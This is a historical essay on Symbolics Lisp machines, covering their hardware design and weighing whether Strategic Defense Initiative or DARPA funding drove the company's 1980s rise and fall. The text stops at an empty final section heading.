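# Symbolics Lisp Machines and Strategic Defense Initiative Funding in the 1980s AI Boom and Bust

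## Lisp, expert systems and two Pentagon programmes

Symbolics, an American computer company, was the leading maker of Lisp machines in the 1980s. These were single-user computers with a processor and operating system built for Lisp, the programming language that AI researchers in the United States usually chose. About twenty people, many from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded the company in 1980. Its revenue grew until 1986, then fell for three years in a row, and the company later went bankrupt. The fall in revenue coincided with the start of an "AI winter", a period when funding for AI and interest in it drop sharply after high expectations.

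Dan Weinreb, one of the founders of Symbolics, wrote in *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that many of the company's machines went to researchers on military grants, but that the grants came from DARPA rather than the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, is a Pentagon agency that had been paying for computer research since the early 1960s. SDI, soon nicknamed Star Wars, was the missile defence programme that President Ronald Reagan announced in March 1983. A common explanation for the company's rise and fall, which Weinreb disputed, is that SDI money gave Symbolics an easy market that vanished when the money did.

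### A language of lists and a program of rules

Lisp is short for "list processing". Its designer, John McCarthy, had his first ideas for the language in 1956, and work on a running version began in autumn 1958, according to *The Evolution of Lisp*, a history by Steele and Gabriel, who later helped design the standard version of the language. Nearly everything in Lisp is written as a list in round brackets. `(3 2 1)` is a list of three numbers. `(+ 3 2)` is also a list, but its first item names an operation, so Lisp evaluates it to 5. Because programs and data look alike, a program can build a new list and then run it as a program. Lists can also hold other lists and can grow or shrink while the program runs, which suits a researcher who does not know beforehand how large or complex the material will be.

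This freedom uses a lot of memory. A Lisp system stores each item of a list in a cell made of two addresses, one pointing to the item and the other to the next cell. It also has to find the cells a program no longer needs and free them for reuse, a process called garbage collection.

An expert system is a program that applies hand-written rules, taken from human specialists, to a narrow task. Weinreb's example is the Authorizer's Assistant, which the company Inference wrote for American Express. It ran on Symbolics machines and helped telephone staff judge whether somebody was using a charge card fraudulently. A rule in such a program might be that the clerk should ask for identification if a purchase is far above the customer's usual spending and the shop is a long way from the customer's home. A programmer could write that rule as a list, and a Lisp program could search hundreds of such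 lists for those that fitted the case. A master's thesis that Weinreb read with approval put the American Express system's internal rate of return at 45 to 67 per cent. That system was one of the successes, but by Weinreb's own account a lot of Symbolics's sales rested on the promise of expert systems, which was a less secure basis than proven results.

### Why researchers wanted computers of their own

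Around 1980, serious computer users shared machines. Weinreb recalled that fifteen researchers at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory worked on one computer with a processor running at about one megahertz and roughly two megabytes of main memory. This arrangement, called time-sharing, relied on people at a keyboard spending most of their time thinking. While one user paused, the computer could move that user's program to disk, run someone else's, and load the first program again when its user resumed typing.

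Large Lisp programs overloaded shared computers. *LISP Machine Progress Report* (Bawden, Greenblatt and colleagues, 1977) describes how this happened with advanced editors, debuggers and MACSYMA, a large algebra program. These programs used so much memory, and required the user's attention so often, that the disk could not keep up, and the computer spent much of its time moving pieces of programs in and out of memory. A bigger shared computer was a poor remedy because the price rose faster than the capacity and users still competed for memory.

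The hardware also limited how large any one program could be. Most serious Lisp work ran on the PDP-10, a computer made by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It had 36-bit words and 18-bit addresses, so a list cell, which holds two addresses, fitted exactly into one word. This made the PDP-10 fast at Lisp, but 18 bits can distinguish only 262,144 words, a little over one megabyte in modern terms, and the MIT group expected future AI programs to need five or ten times that. DEC did extend the addressing, but Steele and Gabriel explain that longer addresses meant using two words for every cell and redesigning almost all of a Lisp system's internal structures. Only two versions of Lisp made the change. DEC then dropped the PDP-10 design in favour of the VAX, a newer line that ran large Lisp programs badly.

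Peter Deutsch of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center published a proposal for a single-user Lisp computer in 1973. At MIT, the programmer Richard Greenblatt (1974) set out his own design in *The LISP Machine*, with a target price of about $70,000. Each user would have a whole processor, and the computer would run "the same speed at 3pm as 3am". This appealed to people who had got used to working at night because the shared machine was faster then.

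### From MIT to Symbolics and its rivals

DARPA helped fund the project from the start. Greenblatt's 1974 paper and the 1977 progress report both acknowledge that the agency, then still often called ARPA, supported the laboratory's research "in part". The group built a prototype called CONS, then an improved machine, the CADR, with a processor adapted to the operations that Lisp programs perform most often. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), Greenblatt said that about 35 were built at MIT. The laboratory would provide one to anyone with $50,000 in a research contract. The first buyers of Lisp machines were therefore mostly holders of research grants, and they bought them some years before either Strategic Computing or SDI existed.

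By 1979 people at other institutions also wanted Lisp machines. Greenblatt attributed some of this demand to DARPA, which he said had "pumped up" what AI was going to do, to everyone's later regret. He wanted a company that would finance itself, and he thought advance payments of $80,000 each from several willing customers would be enough to start. Russell Noftsker, a former administrator of the laboratory, wanted venture capital, and most of the team agreed with him. Greenblatt founded Lisp Machines Incorporated (LMI) in 1979, and Noftsker's group founded Symbolics in April 1980.

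The split led to a long quarrel. In *The Road to GNU*, Richard Stallman (1983) accused Symbolics of stripping the laboratory of its programmers, probably on purpose. Weinreb answered that the company had hired four full-time staff and one part-timer from the laboratory, and that a single company would have hired the same people.

Both companies licensed the software from MIT. Symbolics at first had salaries to pay but no computers for its staff, so it came to an arrangement with the laboratory's director, Patrick Winston, described in *Symbolics, Inc*, a student paper by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues on the company's failure. The staff kept working at MIT on the laboratory's machines, and the laboratory could use Symbolics software internally for free. Symbolics therefore started with a design, software and working space that DARPA had helped to pay for, regardless of where its later customers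 got their money.

Symbolics' first product, the LM-2 of 1981, was the CADR design rebuilt on printed circuit boards. It was so close to the original that a user could move a disk pack from one to the other. The 3600 series came soon after and, according to Steele and Gabriel, led the industry in performance for the next five years. LMI sold copies of the CADR and then its own machine, the Lambda.

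Two much larger companies also entered the business. Xerox, whose research centre had influenced the MIT project from the beginning, sold a line of machines running Interlisp, a different dialect of Lisp from MIT's. Texas Instruments bought some LMI machines, invested in a joint hardware venture with LMI and licensed its software. It then brought out the Explorer series in competition with LMI, as Greenblatt told the Computer History Museum.

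### Strategic Computing and Star Wars

While these companies were finding their first customers, the Pentagon started two programmes with similar names. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest history of one of them. DARPA commissioned the work, argued with the two historians over who would control its conclusions, and withdrew its support before they finished. They never got full access to the agency's files, but they didn't have to write favourably about it.

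Strategic Computing was a DARPA programme to produce machine intelligence. Congress approved it, and Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983. Over the following ten years DARPA spent about $1 billion on it, more than its computing office had spent in the previous two decades. Robert Kahn, who headed that office, drew the plan as a pyramid. Shared chip-making facilities and other infrastructure formed the base, followed by microelectronics, new computer designs and AI software, with machine intelligence at the top. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, doubted that generals or members of Congress would pay for a pyramid, so he insisted on products they could picture: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help a fleet commander manage a battle. Lynn Conway, a chip designer who joined from outside the agency, reworked the plan into a form Cooper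 could sell. She then helped to run the programme, in growing conflict with Kahn over who was in charge.

DARPA funded Strategic Computing with new money and left its existing budget for computer research alone. This mattered to Symbolics because laboratories that had been buying computers with ordinary DARPA grants could continue to do so, while the new programme provided a second source of funds.

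SDI had a different purpose, to defend the United States against ballistic missiles. The White House suspected, correctly, that much of the Pentagon disliked the idea, and in 1984 it gave the programme a separate office, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), assembled largely from research already under way at other agencies. Cooper, one of the sceptics, told Roland and Shiman years later that he had moved as many missile defence projects as he could out of DARPA and "got rid of them". His account is consistent with a December 1984 review of military uses for the new computers by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers. The board endorsed missile defence as one of those uses, and by then DARPA had already handed that work to SDIO.

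People still confused the two programmes, with some reason. Reagan announced SDI in March 1983, while DARPA was still drafting its computing plan. Both names began with "Strategic", and both programmes were at first partly inside DARPA. According to Roland and Shiman, Cooper had named SDI. The programmes also overlapped in subject matter, since a missile shield would have needed software to run it, and critics argued that nobody knew how to write a program of that size without dangerous errors. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, formed in the early 1980s over concerns about computers and nuclear war, campaigned against both. Some opponents believed that the government was hiding part of the cost of Star Wars inside Strategic Computing. Roland and Shiman found that such fears faded as the programmes diverged, though even they refer in passing to Star Wars as the "sister program".

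The same blur is present in the claim about Symbolics. Graylin and colleagues write that Star Wars led DARPA to fund many expert system projects, and that many of those projects used Symbolics machines. That sentence makes DARPA's spending on AI a consequence of missile defence. DARPA had in fact been supporting AI at MIT for years before Reagan's speech, and the large increase that followed the speech had its own plan, its own managers and its own line in the budget. (The students are not always safe on dates: they put the invention of Lisp itself in the early 1950s.)

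Much of the urgency behind Strategic Computing came from Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national effort announced in 1981 to build computers that could reason, with AI software running on much faster hardware. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford specialist in expert systems whose work DARPA had long supported, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* that Japan was about to take the lead in a technology Americans had invented. Many computer scientists thought the book alarmist, but Congress took the warning seriously, and DARPA's leaders used its anxiety when they asked for funds.

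Fear of Japan also led private companies to fund research. In January 1983 a group of American electronics and computer firms formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which by 1985 had twenty-one members and a research budget approaching $70 million. Greenblatt remembered MCC as a big user of Lisp machines and a large customer of LMI, so the industry had at least one important buyer whose money did not come through DARPA or SDIO.

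In 1985, a university laboratory or defence contractor might have bought a Lisp machine with money from an ordinary DARPA grant, Strategic Computing or an SDI contract. None of these paid for the machines that ran the American Express system. Who paid for Lisp machines, and how much did the military share matter to Symbolics? Did the company's sales fall after 1986 because that money had gone?

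## How a Symbolics machine ran Lisp

A well-equipped Lisp machine in the mid-1980s cost about $100,000 and served one person at a time. Tom Knight, who designed the MIT processors that Symbolics started from, had explained the case for such a computer in his master's thesis, *Implementation of a List Processing Machine* (Knight, 1979). He complained that the PDP-10 had too few addresses, that sharing one processor was a strain, and that compiled Lisp took up too much memory. Lisp is also difficult to run on any computer because the text of a program does not specify what type of data each operation will receive. Much of the special hardware in a Symbolics machine was there to deal with this problem.

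### Running out of addresses

A PDP-10 program could address only 262,144 (2^18) words because addresses were 18 bits long. At 36 bits per word, that is 9,437,184 bits, or about 1.18 million bytes. Graylin and colleagues give the limit as "256 Kilobytes", less than a quarter of the true figure, because they count each word as one byte. The true limit was still tight, and more memory or a larger disk would not have helped, since the program could not address the extra words.

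Knight's CADR processor used 32-bit words, with 24 bits for the address, so it could address 16.8 million words, 64 times as many as the PDP-10. Each word held only one address, so an ordinary list cell took two words instead of one. The designers saved most of the extra space by putting a two-bit code in each word to show where the rest of the list was. If the next item was in the next word, the list needed no second address, so `(A B C D)` took four words rather than eight.

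Most of those 16.8 million words had to be on disk. A typical CADR had room for about 128,000 words in main memory and fetched the others when a program needed them. The disk took about 30 milliseconds to respond, long enough for the processor to run more than 160,000 basic cycles. A machine like this runs well only if it seldom has to go to the disk, so the amount of space programs took up mattered a good deal.

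### Shorter programs and microcode

Knight showed the saving with a Lisp function that computes the factorial of a number. It finds the factorial of 4 (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) by multiplying 4 by the factorial of 3, and so on down to 1. The compiled function took 10 instructions and 160 bits on the CADR, and 16 instructions and 576 bits on the PDP-10, 3.6 times as many bits. The CADR's shorter instructions, 16 bits against 36, contributed more to the saving than its smaller number of instructions.

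The CADR could use short instructions because they never contained a full memory address. An instruction either referred to something like "the first argument of the current function", which takes only a few bits, or used data on the stack, a pile of values where each operation takes its inputs from the top and leaves its result there. A single instruction could also combine steps that the PDP-10 compiler had to write out separately. For example, one of the ten subtracts 1 from the number and then calls the factorial function with the result. The comparison covers only one small function, chosen by Knight, the CADR's designer, and it measures size rather than speed. Knight did not think his instruction set was the most compact possible, and he pointed to an earlier design with 8-bit instructions.

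The CADR carried out each of these instructions by running a short routine of simpler steps, called microcode, from a fast memory inside the processor. Little in the circuits was specific to Lisp. Bawden and colleagues called the CADR's predecessor "a very unspecialized machine", and Knight programmed the CADR to imitate the Nova, a small commercial computer. Because the microcode was in writable memory, the MIT group could try a new instruction set without rebuilding the hardware. Users could also compile their own functions into microcode to make them faster. Knight considered this a strong argument for giving each person their own computer, since it is very hard to protect users from each other when any of them can change the processor's instructions.

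Symbolics kept this arrangement in its first product, the LM-2. For the 3600 series it designed new circuits specifically for Lisp, and the most important of these handled type tags.

### One addition on two kinds of processor

In Fortran or C, a programmer declares that `x` is an integer, so the compiler can choose the processor's integer addition before the program runs. A Lisp variable has no fixed type. The expression `(+ x y)` may receive two integers the first time it runs, an integer and a decimal the second time, and a list, by mistake, the third. The same pattern of bits can be a number or the address of a list, so Lisp systems attach a tag to each value, a few bits that give its type.

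Suppose `x` is 3 and `y` is 2. On a processor without tag hardware, such as DEC's VAX or the Motorola 68020, the tag takes up part of an ordinary word, and the program has to handle it with ordinary instructions:

1. Isolate the tag of `x` and compare it with the code for a small integer. If it differs, jump to a slower routine for other types.
2. Do the same for `y`.
3. Remove or shift the tags so that they do not spoil the sum.
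4. Add the two numbers.
5. Check that the result is not too large for the space available.
6. Put an integer tag on the result.

Well-chosen tag codes can merge or drop some of these steps. The programmer can avoid others by declaring the types or by telling the compiler to leave out the checks. The program then runs faster, but if `y` is a list, the processor may add the list's address to 3 and continue with a meaningless number.

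*Symbolics Architecture* (Moon, 1987) describes the same addition on the 3600 series, which Moon helped design. The processor does it in one instruction. It takes both values from the stack, and one circuit adds them as integers and checks the size of the result while another examines their tags. If the machine has the optional floating-point accelerator, that also starts on the sum in case the numbers are decimals. Here both tags indicate small integers, so the processor puts 5 on top of the stack. This takes one cycle, about 200 billionths of a second, and by the end the processor has decoded the next instruction.

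If `y` had been 2.5, the tag circuit would have blocked the integer result and passed control to microcode, which converts both numbers to a common form and adds them again. If `y` had been a list, the instruction would have signalled an error, and the programmer could have opened the debugger at that point. The machine computes the integer sum before the type check finishes and discards it if the check fails, so the check usually adds no time.

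P. T. Withington of Symbolics illustrated why the check on size also matters in *The Lisp Machine: Noble Experiment or Fabulous Failure?* (1991). In C, adding 2,147,483,647 to itself can give −2, because the true answer does not fit in a signed 32-bit integer. Lisp gives 4,294,967,294, because it switches to a larger form of integer when needed.

Tags took up space. Moon calculated that the four extra bits in each word added 10 per cent to the main memory and 11 per cent to the disk space needed for numerical data. He thought the tags were well worth the extra space because the programs he had in mind were large and experimental and always had some errors, so switching the checks off was never safe.

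Peter Steenkiste and John Hennessy of Stanford University estimated how much time tag hardware could save. For *LISP on a Reduced-Instruction-Set-Processor*, they adapted a Lisp compiler to a fast, simple processor with none of the Symbolics circuits. *Tags and Type Checking in LISP* (1987) then compared hardware and software methods. In their experiments, Lisp programs that did little arithmetic spent about 22 per cent of their time handling tags. Hardware that eliminated all of that time would have let those programs run about 1.3 times as fast. This was a useful gain, but a general-purpose processor could match it by being somewhat faster at everything else.

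### Recovering memory while the program runs

A Lisp program constantly creates new list cells and abandons many of them soon after. Garbage collection, which reclaims the abandoned cells, had a bad reputation because it could halt a program without warning while the system rearranged its memory. Knight's machine used Henry Baker's method, which spreads the work over many small steps while the program keeps running.

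The garbage collector marks a region of memory as "old space" and copies everything still in use there to "new space". It replaces each object it moves with a forwarding pointer, a specially tagged word containing the new address. The program is still running, so it may read a reference to something in old space. The hardware checks every read for such references. When it finds one, it interrupts the program, a short routine copies the object if necessary and corrects the reference, and the program resumes. Meanwhile, the collector reads through all of new space and corrects any remaining references in the same way. After that, nothing refers to old space, and the system can reuse it.

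An ordinary processor can use Baker's method, but the program needs extra instructions whenever it reads a pointer. Tags also help here because they let the hardware tell an address from an integer with the same bits.

In 1984 Symbolics added a second collector for short-lived objects. *Spaceborne VHSIC Multiprocessor System for AI Applications*, a joint NASA and Symbolics paper by Lum, Shrobe and Aspinall, explains that most objects in a Lisp system last only seconds or minutes. The new collector therefore grouped objects by age and concentrated on the youngest. It still had to find every reference to them from older data, which would normally mean searching the whole memory. The hardware avoided this by recording each page of memory into which the program wrote a pointer to something newer, so the collector had to search only those pages.

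Russell Noftsker, the company's first chief executive, told Graylin and fellow students that programs ran faster with this collector than with no garbage collection. That is possible, because clearing out dead objects leaves the live ones on fewer pages, which reduces disk accesses. The students report no figures to support the claim.

### An operating system in the same language

Symbolics wrote its entire operating system in Lisp. According to the *Symbolics Technical Summary* (1985), this came to more than half a million lines, including the windows, the editor, electronic mail and the network software. Customers received much of the source code and could change it. (Noftsker recalled that the company eventually stopped being so open, after it became clear that Texas Instruments was reverse-engineering the system.)

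Because the system and the user's program were in the same language, there was no firm boundary between them. A programmer could add a menu or a mail message to a new program by calling the functions that the system itself used. When something failed, the debugger could show the chain of function calls that led to it, with the names and values of the variables, even in compiled code. The programmer could then correct one function, compile it alone, and continue. This worked because a compiled function reached each function it called through a separate cell, instead of containing that function's address. When the programmer replaced a function, the system changed its cell, and every caller then used the new version.

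This was different from the usual practice of the time, in which a programmer edited a file, recompiled the program and restarted it. Knight had wanted to go further, and in his thesis he imagined a system that would warn a programmer who changed one function about others that might no longer work.

### From the LM-2 to the Ivory chip

Computer History Wiki's *Symbolics* divides the company's computers into four generations. The processor shrank with each one, from a cabinet full of standard components to a single chip.

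| Generation | Years of introduction | Processor | Address length | Some prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-2 | 1981 | MIT's CADR design, with Lisp in microcode | 24 bits | About $150,000 for the earliest commercial Lisp machines |
| 3600, 3670, 3640, 3675, 3645 | 1983–1985 | Several boards of standard chips, with circuits for Lisp | 28 bits | About $130,000 for a high-end model |
| 3650, 3620, 3610 | 1986 | Custom gate arrays | 28 bits | $65,900 (3650), $49,900 (3620) |
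| MacIvory, XL400 | 1988–1989 | Single Ivory chip | 32 bits | $21,900 (MacIvory with Macintosh), $64,900 (XL400) |

The early prices are the least certain. Withington gives $150,000 as the starting price for Lisp machines in general. The $130,000 figure comes from readers' comments on the blog lemonodor (2005), apparently about a 3670 bought in 1985. The later figures come from announcements made at the time.

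The LM-2 had one megabyte of main memory and an 80-megabyte disk, according to the Computer History Museum. Symbolics meant it as a stopgap and discontinued it in 1983. The company announced its own design, the 3600, in June 1982 and released it in 1983, a year behind schedule. The original 3600 was about the size of a household refrigerator. Symbolics added the 3670 and the more compact 3640 in 1984, then the 3675 and 3645 in 1985, which fetched instructions ahead of time and could run programs up to 50 per cent faster. By autumn 1985 the company had installed more than 1,500 systems.

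Symbolics introduced the 3650 in July 1986, with the main processor reduced to one board. The company's announcement, preserved as the Computer History Museum's *Symbolics 3650*, gives a price of $65,900 with four megabytes of memory. The smaller 3620 started at $49,900, according to the Centre for Computing History's *Symbolics 3620*. Greenblatt had hoped in 1974 to build a Lisp machine for about $70,000, and Symbolics was now selling one for less, even without adjusting for the high inflation since then. The 3610 cost less still, but it was a delivery machine, licensed only to run finished programs, while the others were development machines for writing them. In 1988 the 3600 series still ranged in price from $36,000 to $125,000.

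Symbolics announced the Ivory chip in 1987. It had 40-bit words, with 32 bits for data or an address and 8 for tags and list codes. According to Tech Monitor, the company claimed that the chip would run three times as fast as the existing 3600 processors and that it was the first single-chip Lisp processor for commercial use, though Texas Instruments had a rival claim. The instruction set was stable enough by then for Symbolics to fix the microcode permanently in the chip.

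The chip's first customer was NASA, which wanted it for a computer to be used in space. At the British launch, Symbolics said it was also in talks with two major suppliers to the Ministry of Defence. The chip also let Symbolics build Lisp into other companies' computers, as with the MacIvory, a board that fitted inside an Apple Macintosh II. The complete system cost $21,900 when it went on sale in limited numbers in October 1988, and the board alone was to cost $10,900 from the following March. These lower prices came two years after the company's revenue had started to fall.

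### The claim of tenfold productivity

Noftsker, who had run the company that sold the machines, claimed that someone writing Lisp on a Symbolics machine could be ten times as productive as on a VAX or a similar computer. Graylin and colleagues repeat his figure without any measurement to support it. Moon's 1987 article, where such a measurement would be expected, has timings for computers but none for programmers. A fair test would have timed comparable programmers doing the same task on both kinds of machine. The tenfold figure is a sales claim, though the quick cycle of editing and testing probably did save experienced users a lot of time.

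Moon compared the speed of processors with the same cycle time, to isolate the effect of their design. On a Lisp test program named Boyer, the Symbolics 3640 ran 2.1 times as fast as the Motorola 68020. It ran 1.75 times as fast as the VAX 11/780 when the VAX used one Lisp system, and 3.9 times as fast when the VAX used DEC's own Common Lisp. The 3640 made all its usual checks during these tests, while the other two had theirs switched off.

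Moon warned readers not to take the numbers very seriously. The two VAX results differ by more than a factor of two on identical hardware, so a better compiler could increase speed as much as a special processor. Moon had also scaled the 68020 down from its actual speed of 16 megahertz to 10. At full speed, it would have cut the Symbolics machine's lead from a factor of 2.1 to about 1.3. But a small test program doesn't measure the value of the garbage collector or the debugging tools, which were a large part of what the customer was paying for.

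The advantage disappeared outside Lisp. On a standard test of Fortran arithmetic, the VAX was 1.8 times as fast as the 3640. Noftsker conceded that a well-written database would also run faster on a VAX. Symbolics sold compilers for Fortran and Pascal, with good debugging tools, but few people would buy a Lisp machine mainly to run Fortran. Databases were a more serious weakness because corporate computing departments depended on them.

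The system was also hard to learn. It had its own commands and menus, and even experienced programmers were often reluctant to start again. Moon told Graylin and colleagues that the designers had pictured a user doing exploratory programming, and that running standard software from elsewhere "was never a goal". That description fits an AI researcher at MIT or a DARPA-funded laboratory much better than a bank or an insurance company. Such researchers had sound technical reasons to want the machine in the early 1980s, whichever programme was paying.

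Those reasons depended on how good the alternatives were. Moon expected ordinary processors to stay "a couple of years ahead" in speed and in price for a given speed, because their market was far larger. He took some comfort in the processor usually making up less than a quarter of a system's cost, and he believed that Symbolics's software would keep a similar lead. In 1991 Withington wrote that compilers could handle many of the problems that microcode had once solved. He still thought Lisp machines were competitive on demanding Lisp programs, but Symbolics had by then shrunk to about a sixth of its former size.

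## What the people involved say about Star Wars money

The claim that Star Wars paid for many Symbolics machines comes from Russell Noftsker, the company's chairman during its years of growth. He made it to Graylin and colleagues, four MIT students writing a course paper on Symbolics in autumn 1998. They report in one sentence, mostly in their own words, that researchers funded through Star Wars, "directly or by contract", had bought many of the machines. They don't name the researchers or give the number of machines. No named witness supports the rest of the Star Wars explanation.

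### The students' argument

The case that Graylin and colleagues build on Noftsker's remark has four steps:

1. SDI paid for expert systems, which the students call a key component of the programme.
2. The people building those systems bought Symbolics machines, because these were the best computers for large Lisp programs and no Unix workstation was yet a serious alternative.
3. The officials who distributed SDI money did not demand cost-effective results. This made the market "forgiving", and Symbolics could do well in it despite high prices, late deliveries and a lack of focus.
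4. Sales fell when the money ended.

The students say explicitly that SDI money went to Symbolics' customers rather than directly to the company. A search for contracts between Symbolics and the missile defence office would therefore prove little, whether or not it found any.

The students are more cautious about the fall in sales than the common version of the story is, writing only that part of the drop "coincided" with the end of Star Wars. They give three reasons for the timing of the company's rise and fall: Symbolics had sold a machine to nearly everyone willing to pay $100,000 for one, SDI money had kept the company in business, and, "most importantly", Sun's general-purpose workstations had become good enough to replace Symbolics machines.

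The students needed Star Wars mainly to explain why Symbolics had grown so fast early on, since they thought it had the same faults from the beginning, such as unclear goals and engineers who ignored customers. They took their theory from Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of missile guidance in which the engineer Charles Draper succeeds partly by winning over the military officials who pay him. They found no evidence that Symbolics had courted the Pentagon in this way, and concluded that Star Wars had given the company an easy market that it did not have to create. But any generous buyer would explain the growth equally well, and the students themselves mention the excitement over expert systems that Edward Feigenbaum had helped to stir up.

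### Details that fit DARPA better

Some of the paper's mistakes concern who was paying. Graylin and colleagues describe Star Wars as "overseen by DARPA", although SDIO ran it from 1984. They also say the market was forgiving in the early years, before Symbolics went public. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT master's thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, dates the public offering to November 1984. That was only twenty months after Reagan announced SDI. Symbolics had been selling computers since 1981, so Star Wars cannot explain its first two years of sales.

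The students also suggest that SDI was partly a hedge against Japanese progress in AI, but that was a motive for Strategic Computing, not SDI. In all three cases, they seem to be calling DARPA's spending "Star Wars."

The students also wrongly say that Star Wars had ended by 1988. It continued into the 1990s, though a cut in its AI work could have had a similar effect on Symbolics. They make less important errors too, dating the company's incorporation to 1985 instead of 1980 and putting the removal of Noftsker and the company's president, Brian Sear, in January 1998, ten years late. The paper is more reliable on life inside Symbolics, where the students could draw on blunt emails from David Moon and several interviews.

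People had been discussing AI and Star Wars together long before 1998. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky lists his June 1985 article for *The Atlantic*, which explained SDI's software problems and AI to general readers. Since SDIO had taken over DARPA's missile defence projects, a laboratory could also have bought a Symbolics machine with DARPA money in 1983 and used it for Star Wars two years later. Noftsker's remark may therefore have been imprecise rather than false.

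### Weinreb puts DARPA in its place

Dan Weinreb published his own explanation of Symbolics' failure in November 2007 (linked in lemonodor's *Why Did Symbolics Fail?*, 2007) and came across the students' paper soon afterwards. He called the paper excellent but did not think Noftsker was right that Star Wars had funded many of the buyers. He wrote that DARPA had funded many of them and that the students' claims would be right if readers replaced "Star Wars" with "DARPA" throughout.

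This substitution solves the problem with the dates, because DARPA was already paying for AI research when Symbolics sold its first computers. It also makes sense of the references to DARPA's oversight and to Japan. However, DARPA did not end in the late 1980s, so the last part of the argument would have to be that sales fell because DARPA cut its spending on AI. Weinreb accepted the students' claim about lenient officials along with the rest, and gave no example of a project that DARPA had indulged.

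Weinreb's account suggests that DARPA's money explains only part of Symbolics' business. He divided customers into a primary group, who used Lisp machines to develop software, and a secondary group, who ran programs that someone else had written. The primary group included universities and corporate research laboratories, and many of these customers had money that "ultimately" came from DARPA grants. Weinreb said Symbolics had great success with the primary group but did badly in the secondary market, which it needed to succeed in the long run.

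Weinreb's account of the cuts is less independent than his account of the grants. In a November 2007 post, he first listed the causes as cheap workstations, better Lisp software for ordinary computers, the backlash against expert systems, poor management and expensive leases. He mentioned DARPA's cuts only later in the post, while commenting on Phillips's thesis, and introduced the point with "Oh, of course". Her thesis may have reminded him of something he already knew, but his agreement with her that the cuts were important is not separate evidence.

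### Phillips on dependence on the government

Phillips cites the students' paper several times, but she attributes the military money to DARPA, not Star Wars. She writes that DARPA's research spending had by itself made up a large part of the AI market, and that the agency began cutting much of it in the late 1980s. In her opinion, AI companies could have survived on corporate customers alone, but their academic origins had made them dependent on the government. Companies with close links to the AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon won the early government contracts, then found it hard to adapt when they had to sell to businesses. She does not say what share of Symbolics's sales depended on DARPA.

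Her strongest statement is that government sponsorship created "an artificial market" for the tools used to build expert systems. The statement is about four software companies, not Symbolics, and she appears to have based it largely on an interview with Chuck Williams, chief technical officer of one of them, Inference. Inference had no strong ties to the leading AI laboratories and had difficulty getting DARPA work, so Williams had some reason to see dependence on DARPA as his competitors' mistake.

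In the same passage, Phillips writes that Strategic Computing gave aerospace companies $700 million to become expert in AI. The figure is hard to believe, because it would have left only about $300 million of the programme's budget for everything else, including chips and university research.

Inference still comes closest in this testimony to being a named example of the students' argument, with DARPA as the source of the money. The company originally wrote its main product, the expert system tool ART, in Lisp for Symbolics workstations. One of its projects was the Pilot's Associate, Strategic Computing's assistant for fighter pilots. Such a company could have turned DARPA money into Symbolics sales, but Phillips does not record which computers the project used or who bought them.

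Inference's first customer, NASA's Johnson Space Center, used ART in the 1980s to build a system for controlling the space shuttle's ascent and descent, and wanted to install it in Mission Control. NASA liked ART but would not accept the Lisp machine it ran on. It needed a version for personal computers, so it wrote its own imitation, called CLIPS, and licensed it cheaply to industry.

If DARPA officials asked for little in the early 1980s, that was a change from a few years before. Phillips, who interviewed Patrick Winston, the former director of MIT's AI laboratory, writes that the agency's support for AI declined in the late 1970s because the research had produced little of clear military use. DARPA had also begun to fund specific projects instead of whole institutions or individuals.

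Phillips relied heavily on Tom Knight, who had helped found Symbolics, for the company's history. Knight told her that by the end the company was under pressure from Sun and from a "decline in government funding and purchasing". He did not attribute the decline to a particular programme. He also recalled that excitement about AI had led many corporations to buy Symbolics machines without knowing what to do with them. These buyers were also forgiving, and their money need not have come from the Pentagon.

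Weinreb thought Phillips's work excellent and made only small corrections, such as to the number of programmers who joined Symbolics from the MIT laboratory, which she gave as fourteen. But the thesis and the students' paper are not fully independent of each other. Knight, Winston and the industry journalist Harvey Newquist gave interviews for both, and both draw on Newquist's book *The Brain Makers*. Phillips also took her revenue figures for Symbolics from the students. She did not interview Noftsker or Weinreb, so she could not ask either of them about the differences between their memories.

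### Who could have known

Noftsker was in the best position to know who had bought the machines. He also knew DARPA well, having managed the MIT laboratory until 1973 and argued over its budget. But when a university or defence contractor ordered a machine, Symbolics would not necessarily have known which Pentagon programme was funding the purchase. Noftsker was also speaking more than a decade after most of the sales, and the students may have made his account less precise when they summarised it.

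In April 2007 Noftsker wrote an account of his career on his Wikipedia user page, *User:Russell Noftsker*, because, he complained, most printed references to him contained errors. He blamed the company's fall on Moore's law, the rapid and regular improvement of mass-produced chips, which overtook the Symbolics machines before the company could switch to them. His co-founder Jack Holloway had seen the danger as early as December 1979, when he said that they would need a single-chip workstation selling for $5,000 by summer 1984, and a large chip manufacturer to build Lisp's type tags into its ordinary products by the end of the decade. Noftsker recalled that three of the venture capital investors did not accept this plan. His explanation does not involve Star Wars, and Symbolics could have lost its customers even if the Pentagon had kept paying them.

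Weinreb is more convincing than Noftsker about who the main military funder was. He had worked on the software, knew the research laboratories that used it, and stayed until 1988, long enough to see both the best year and the start of the decline. His account fits the dates better, and Phillips's sources also spoke of DARPA or of the government in general. However, he was less likely than Noftsker to have seen the sales records, and he was writing about twenty years later. He was suitably tentative, saying only that he did not "think" Noftsker was right.

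People's memories are not enough to establish how much each programme spent. Finding out whether SDI paid for many expert systems would require SDIO's budgets and contracts. DARPA's purchases are easier to trace because one of its managers, Ronald Ohlander, set up a programme to help AI researchers obtain expensive computers. Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* describes this effort. Comparing the company's accounts with each programme's spending, year by year, would test the claim that sales fell because military money dried up.

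Whether the officials were lenient is the hardest part to check. Graylin and colleagues cite no official who awarded the money, and Phillips's sources were mainly company founders, academics and journalists. The terms of the contracts would be better evidence, as would records showing whether DARPA or SDIO cancelled projects that disappointed them.

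## DARPA's Lisp programs and the machines it bought

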